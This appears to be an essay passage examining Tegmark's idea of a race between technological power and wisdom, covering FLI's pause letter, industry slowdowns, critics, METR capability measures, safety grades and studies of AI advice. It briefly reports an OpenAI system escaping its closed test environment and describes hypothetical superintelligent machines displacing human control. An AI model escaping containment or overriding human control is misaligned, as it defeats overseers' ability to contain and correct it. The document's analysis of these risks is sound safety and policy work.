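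In October 2026 Tegmark also discussed where the technology was leading. *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian report of his interview with Brian Keating, says he compared superintelligence to a new species that can copy itself. He asked whether people would still be in charge of the Earth afterwards and, if not, why they should agree to that. He imagined robots that want to cover California with data centers and treat residents who defend their homes as an obstacle. Better safety engineering could answer the question of who would be in charge, but not whether people ought to give up control.

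He also debated the computer scientist Oren Etzioni that month. According to Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, they disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's escape from its closed test environment that summer was rogue AI or human error. But they agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Tegmark discussed losing control of AI again in November on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*.

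### What the companies did

No pause followed the 2023 letter, and companies adopted AI faster. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He considered the letter an overwhelming success by that standard, citing Senate hearings. At the time, though, FLI had described a pause by the competing companies as its "central hope". FLI could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but it is easier to claim success against a goal described afterward. GPT-4, released only days before the letter, might well have led to hearings without it.

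The companies themselves began to talk about slowing down in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period on 12 September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* traces these endorsements to a call by Dario Amodei. He made it a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives".

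On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, so it was proactive safety in Tegmark's sense. It also put Anthropic at a disadvantage in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

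It was still far less than FLI had asked for in 2023, when it called on every laboratory to halt for at least six months. A delay at one company leaves its competitors free to keep training.

There is no good evidence that FLI caused any of this. Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own standards for alignment and security, and he rejects FLI's policy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is almost exactly what Tegmark wrote in 2015. FLI may have made it easier for executives to discuss a slowdown, as Tegmark intended, but so did Coxon's resignation and the progress of AI.

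OpenAI's leaders have since come closer to the idea behind the Statement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to the intelligence of superintelligent systems, with safeguards in place before each step up. But the laboratories would make this agreement among themselves, whereas FLI wants independent oversight with the power to prohibit.

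### Who "we" are

Tegmark treats humanity as a single "we" that manages technology and loses the race if technology gets out of hand. Several critics think this hides the fact that some people own the technology and others are harmed by it.

The pause letter's first reference is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote it, objected to the letter within days in *Statement from the Listed Authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI Pause" Letter* (2023). They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as labeling synthetic media, but they thought talk of powerful digital minds distracted from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to hold those companies accountable.

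The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that working on future harms does not rule out working on present ones, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against present harms. The letter also objected to leaving decisions about civilization to "unelected tech leaders". This answers the charge of indifference well, but not the worry about distraction, because politicians have limited time and a warning about extinction may take up most of it. Neither side answered the empirical question of whether that has happened.

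In his review of *Life 3.0* for New Left Review, Leonardo Impett criticizes the book more broadly for saying more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, let alone its role in global capitalism. He adds that the AI safety movement includes wealthy industrialists and did not grow naturally out of engineers' worries. Musk is one such industrialist. He paid for most of FLI's first grants and signed the pause letter, and he also owns the AI company xAI.

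Impett is less fair when he says the book neglects power. He himself recounts that it opens with a company that uses its AI to manipulate elections and create a world state under its own control, so Tegmark had thought about who might own a superintelligence. But the book doesn't describe who owns AI now.

The Declaration is the best reply to these critics. One of its five parts, on concentration of power, opposes monopolies and bailouts and says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society require democratic support. Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, a prominent critic of the technology industry, endorsed the Declaration. FLI now names the companies as opponents, unlike in the 2015 essay. A gain in wisdom may therefore require some people to lose power to others, which is harder to see when that gain is described as humanity's common project.

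### Whether talk of a race makes rivalry worse

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if no race is under way. A government that believes its rivals are racing has a reason to hurry and to distrust offers of cooperation. If a real race follows, competitors may cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict grows. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would rather describe AI as a shared project for the common good.

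Their criticism concerns a race between companies or states, whereas Tegmark's race is between power and wisdom, and winning it would not mean beating China. The danger is that audiences remember only that there is a race and that "we" must win it. Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the pause letter, in which FLI described the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race", so he presumably accepts that people sometimes have to say there is a race in order to stop it.

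Tegmark tells those who want to beat their rivals that the contest "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race", because everyone loses if anyone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. If this is true and everyone knows it, racing is pointless. But that argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier description of the race as a Nash equilibrium, in which each party gains by racing whatever the others do.

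Whether a company expects to gain from racing depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of its system. Suppose that a company earns 4 if it and its rivals all hold back, 10 if it wins the race, and 0 if it loses control (the numbers are again only for illustration). A company that puts the chance of losing control at 80% expects 2 from winning and would rather hold back. A company that puts it at 20% expects 8 and will race, even if it trusts its rivals to hold back. The two options are equally good when the chance is 60%. The company's calculation leaves out what everyone else would lose if it lost control.

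Tegmark gave Albergotti an analogy that reconciles his two accounts. Companies are driving toward a cliff with a lot of money at its edge, but fog hides the edge. Each company gains by driving a little further until one of them goes over. So calling this a "suicide race" can deter only people who already believe that the edge is near.

He also thinks people exaggerate the problem of China. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control, so it has its own reason to stop a Chinese company from building something that could overthrow it. Each government could first restrain its own companies and then negotiate with the others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war. His argument is plausible if Chinese leaders share his view of the risk, but it gives them no reason to hold back if they expect to keep control.

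Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first, so he thinks the race is worth winning. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement. But if negotiations failed and China were determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Tegmark told Albergotti that it does not matter whether you are American or Chinese once you are extinct. Lifland's fallback makes sense only if the winner has a fair chance of surviving.

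## Whether anyone can tell which side is ahead

Power is the easier side of the race to measure, at least for AI. The best-known measure is an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

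### What a time horizon measures

For its earlier estimates, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. An AI system then attempted each task six times. METR fitted a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

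A system with a time horizon of 27 hours usually finishes tasks much faster than a person would, so the figure isn't how long it works alone. It also doesn't mean that the system can do anything a person can do in 27 hours, because most of the tasks are self-contained software problems with checkable answers.

Results are very different for other kinds of work. METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen, and put one model's time horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. The November update also covered tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring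 philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Even for software, the speed of improvement is better established than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

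Time horizons are also an uneven unit of ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. METR's estimates are therefore good evidence that AI is improving quickly at this kind of work, but they don't show that it is 27 times as capable as in March 2025.

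Tests of software skills are weaker evidence about power in Tegmark's broader sense. What an AI system can do to the world also depends on how many copies are running, what they have access to, and who follows their advice. A brilliant programmer with no network connection may have less power than a mediocre one who controls an electricity grid. Two of Tegmark's five headlines from 2015 were about edited embryos and a cobalt bomb, which such tests don't cover.

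### Grades, laws and opinion polls

Nobody has produced a comparable number for wisdom. The most systematic attempt to measure part of it is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts give AI companies school-style grades for safety. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence that FLI had collected by 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance, and "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and FLI averaged their grades.

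Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where a B is worth 3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ in existential safety. The Future of Life Institute had also graded eight of the nine companies in its winter 2025 edition. Since then, four had fallen, three had stayed the same, and only Meta had improved. If these grades measured wisdom, it would have declined slightly in about half a year, while time horizons would have roughly tripled at METR's rate.

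There are several reasons not to read the grades that way. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. A company could publish an excellent safety policy and still release a dangerous model. FLI also has an interest in low grades, because they support its campaign for stricter rules. It convened the panel, which includes Stuart Russell, a signatory of FLI's pause letter. The reviewers work independently, but FLI keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

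Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to certain danger thresholds. This finding depends less on graders' judgment, because readers can check it against the companies' own documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the report as suggesting that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

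Law is the obvious alternative, but the European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose among job applicants. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first set of duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026, so companies have 16 more months to comply. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 22-fold in that time.

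The amendment that postponed these duties also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, so it was not a clear loss for wisdom. The postponed duties have little to do with superintelligence, and a delay may be sensible if companies cannot yet tell how to comply. Counting the laws in force would be a poor measure of wisdom without some way to tell good laws from bad ones.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted in late September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both parties said it was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

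Concern of this kind can help, because politicians rarely pass laws that nobody wants, but it is not the same as wisdom. A person can think AI is moving too fast without knowing which safeguards are missing, and may worry about jobs rather than extinction. Frightened voters can also demand bad policies. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with AI, so many people may want something done without knowing whom to ask. The fleet owners in the fishery example also fully understood the danger and still overfished.

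### Why "ahead" has no plain meaning

Suppose that next year researchers discover how to detect deception in AI systems, an arms treaty collapses, and people come to agree that machines should never govern them. Tegmark's idea of wisdom covers all three, but they have no common unit. Anyone judging whether wisdom grew overall must first decide how much each one matters, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about the answer.

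The choice of goals is especially hard to include when judging which side is ahead. Better safety research nearly always helps, but growing agreement on a goal helps only if the goal is good. Bertrand Russell distinguished means from ends for this reason.

The idea is still meaningful despite this objection, since nobody needs a unit of wisdom to see that a toddler holding a loaded gun has too little of it. But Tegmark also claims that power has been growing faster than wisdom, and comparing their growth requires a scale for each. Wisdom has no such scale, and how fast power seems to grow depends on the scale chosen. Time horizons, for example, grow exponentially when measured in hours but linearly when measured in doublings.

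The best way to tell which side is ahead is to check whether the safeguards that a given capability requires are in place, rather than to compare amounts of power and wisdom. Similarly, an engineer checks whether a bridge can carry the heaviest truck, and doesn't need to know whether trucks or bridges have progressed more. Suppose a new AI model can find serious flaws in banking software. It might require protection against theft of the model, checks on who uses it, and time for banks to fix the flaws. Wisdom is ahead for that capability if all of this is in place before the model is released.

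Russell used this standard when he commented on the AI Safety Index. He said companies had backed away from commitments to release new systems only with safety measures appropriate to their capabilities, and were now planning to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." He was interpreting their plans in the summer, before the delays and talk of slowing down that autumn. But people can investigate his claim one system at a time, unlike the claim that humanity's wisdom is falling behind.

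For this repair to work, somebody has to decide what each capability requires, and at present the companies mostly decide for themselves. The index's reviewers complained that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or clear rules about who makes the decision. Testers also have to know what a system can do. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which is one reason it needed harder ones.

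It is also much easier to show that wisdom is behind than that it is ahead. One missing safeguard shows that it is behind, but to show that it is ahead, someone would need to know that their list of necessary safeguards was complete, and nobody knows what belongs on that list for superintelligence. This fits Tegmark's argument for preparing in advance, but it also means that a supporter of the wisdom race could always say that wisdom is losing, however much safety work people had done. To avoid this, supporters would have to state in advance which safeguards would be enough.

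### Wisdom as knowing what one does not know

Psychologists have tried to define wisdom more narrowly. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven psychological accounts of it. One defines wisdom as expertise in difficult matters of life, and another as balancing people's interests for the common good. Johnson and colleagues think the accounts share the idea that wisdom is a set of strategies for problems that calculation cannot solve, for example because values conflict or because nobody can list the possible outcomes.

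Some strategies deal with the problem itself, such as "avoid the worst case". Others, called metacognitive strategies, help a person choose what to do when strategies conflict. For example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, asks a junior colleague for help because the colleague knows the patient's history better. She has to recognize what she does not know, find someone who does, and decide whether to defer to that person.

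This definition treats wisdom as a quality of someone's reasoning. It therefore leaves out much of what Tegmark includes. An airbag doesn't reason, though the engineers who designed it may have reasoned wisely, and a wise company director might still be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium. But the definition adds something his examples lack, because it counts a regulator who recognizes that the list of safeguards may be incomplete as wiser than one who ticks every box and feels safe.

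Johnson and colleagues agree that wisdom is hard to test. A realistic test has to describe a situation in detail and examine the reasoning as well as the answer, since an unwise person can guess the right answer. They propose giving AI systems difficult social dilemmas and having people score the reasoning against criteria set in advance. They also think such tests can never replace experience, and conclude that society should integrate AI slowly.

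Their narrower definition makes one part of wisdom measurable. Researchers can count how often people admit that they don't know something, and compare people's confidence with how often they are right.

### Whether AI can make people wiser

A technology that gives good advice would add to both power and wisdom, so the two are less separate than Tegmark's image of a race suggests. The AI safety researcher Chris Leong has proposed aiming for a "wisdom explosion", in which wise AI advisers help people make better decisions, including decisions about how to build wiser advisers. This is his version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design successively smarter AI systems. He entered the idea in an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy that the research group AI Impacts held in 2024.

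Another essay, *Tentatively against making AIs "wise"*, opposes the goal. One good reason for doubt is that we often call people wise for having sound intuitions they cannot fully explain. We trust such people because they have a long record of good judgment. A new AI system has no such record on questions that nobody has faced before, so a system that sets out its reasons for people to check would be safer. Johnson and colleagues raise the related question of how humans would know if an AI system were wiser than they are. Leong's process cannot start unless people can tell good advice from bad.

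Recent experiments give reason to worry about whether people can tell which side is ahead. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined only 6% of the time.

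Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the experiment that asked about confidence, people with AI were much more confident, averaging 75.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, and some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants declined 39% of the questions and got 27% right without advice, but declined only 7% and got 14% right with it. Over six questions, that works out to an average loss of about 4 cents without advice and 39 cents with it, although anyone could have lost nothing by declining every question.

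The results from Marcoccia and colleagues show that people are poor at noticing when AI advice is wrong, which matters most for decisions where nobody can look up the right answer. They do not show that AI makes people's judgment worse on average, because the researchers made sure the advice was bad. Newer models often answered most of the same questions correctly. Not every study finds that AI harms self-knowledge. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, those with AI assistance predicted their own final test scores about as accurately as those without it.

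AI can also encourage humility when designed to. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to talk with an AI system either about the limits of their own knowledge or about something unrelated. The first group's scores on a humility questionnaire rose about 0.19 points more than the second group's on a 7-point scale, and the difference was still there two weeks later. The effect is small, and people who describe themselves as humbler do not necessarily make better decisions.

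The best evidence that AI can improve decisions comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts the others did not, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling what it knew. In two thirds of the groups, an AI system followed the discussion without knowing the facts about the candidates. It summarized the conversation, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

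All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%) and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (56.5%). When the AI system addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. A group succeeded only if its vote was unanimous, and AI also made unanimous votes more common, so some of the improvement may reflect easier agreement rather than better judgment. Córdova and colleagues did not compare the AI system with a human facilitator, who might have done as well.

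This system improved decisions without telling anyone what to think, which avoids the danger that people will believe a wrong answer. It supplied missing knowledge, which is one kind of wisdom, by drawing out what the members already knew. But the members all earned a bonus if they agreed on the best candidate, so nobody gained by withholding information. Rival AI companies have no shared incentive like this, and better discussion would not create one.
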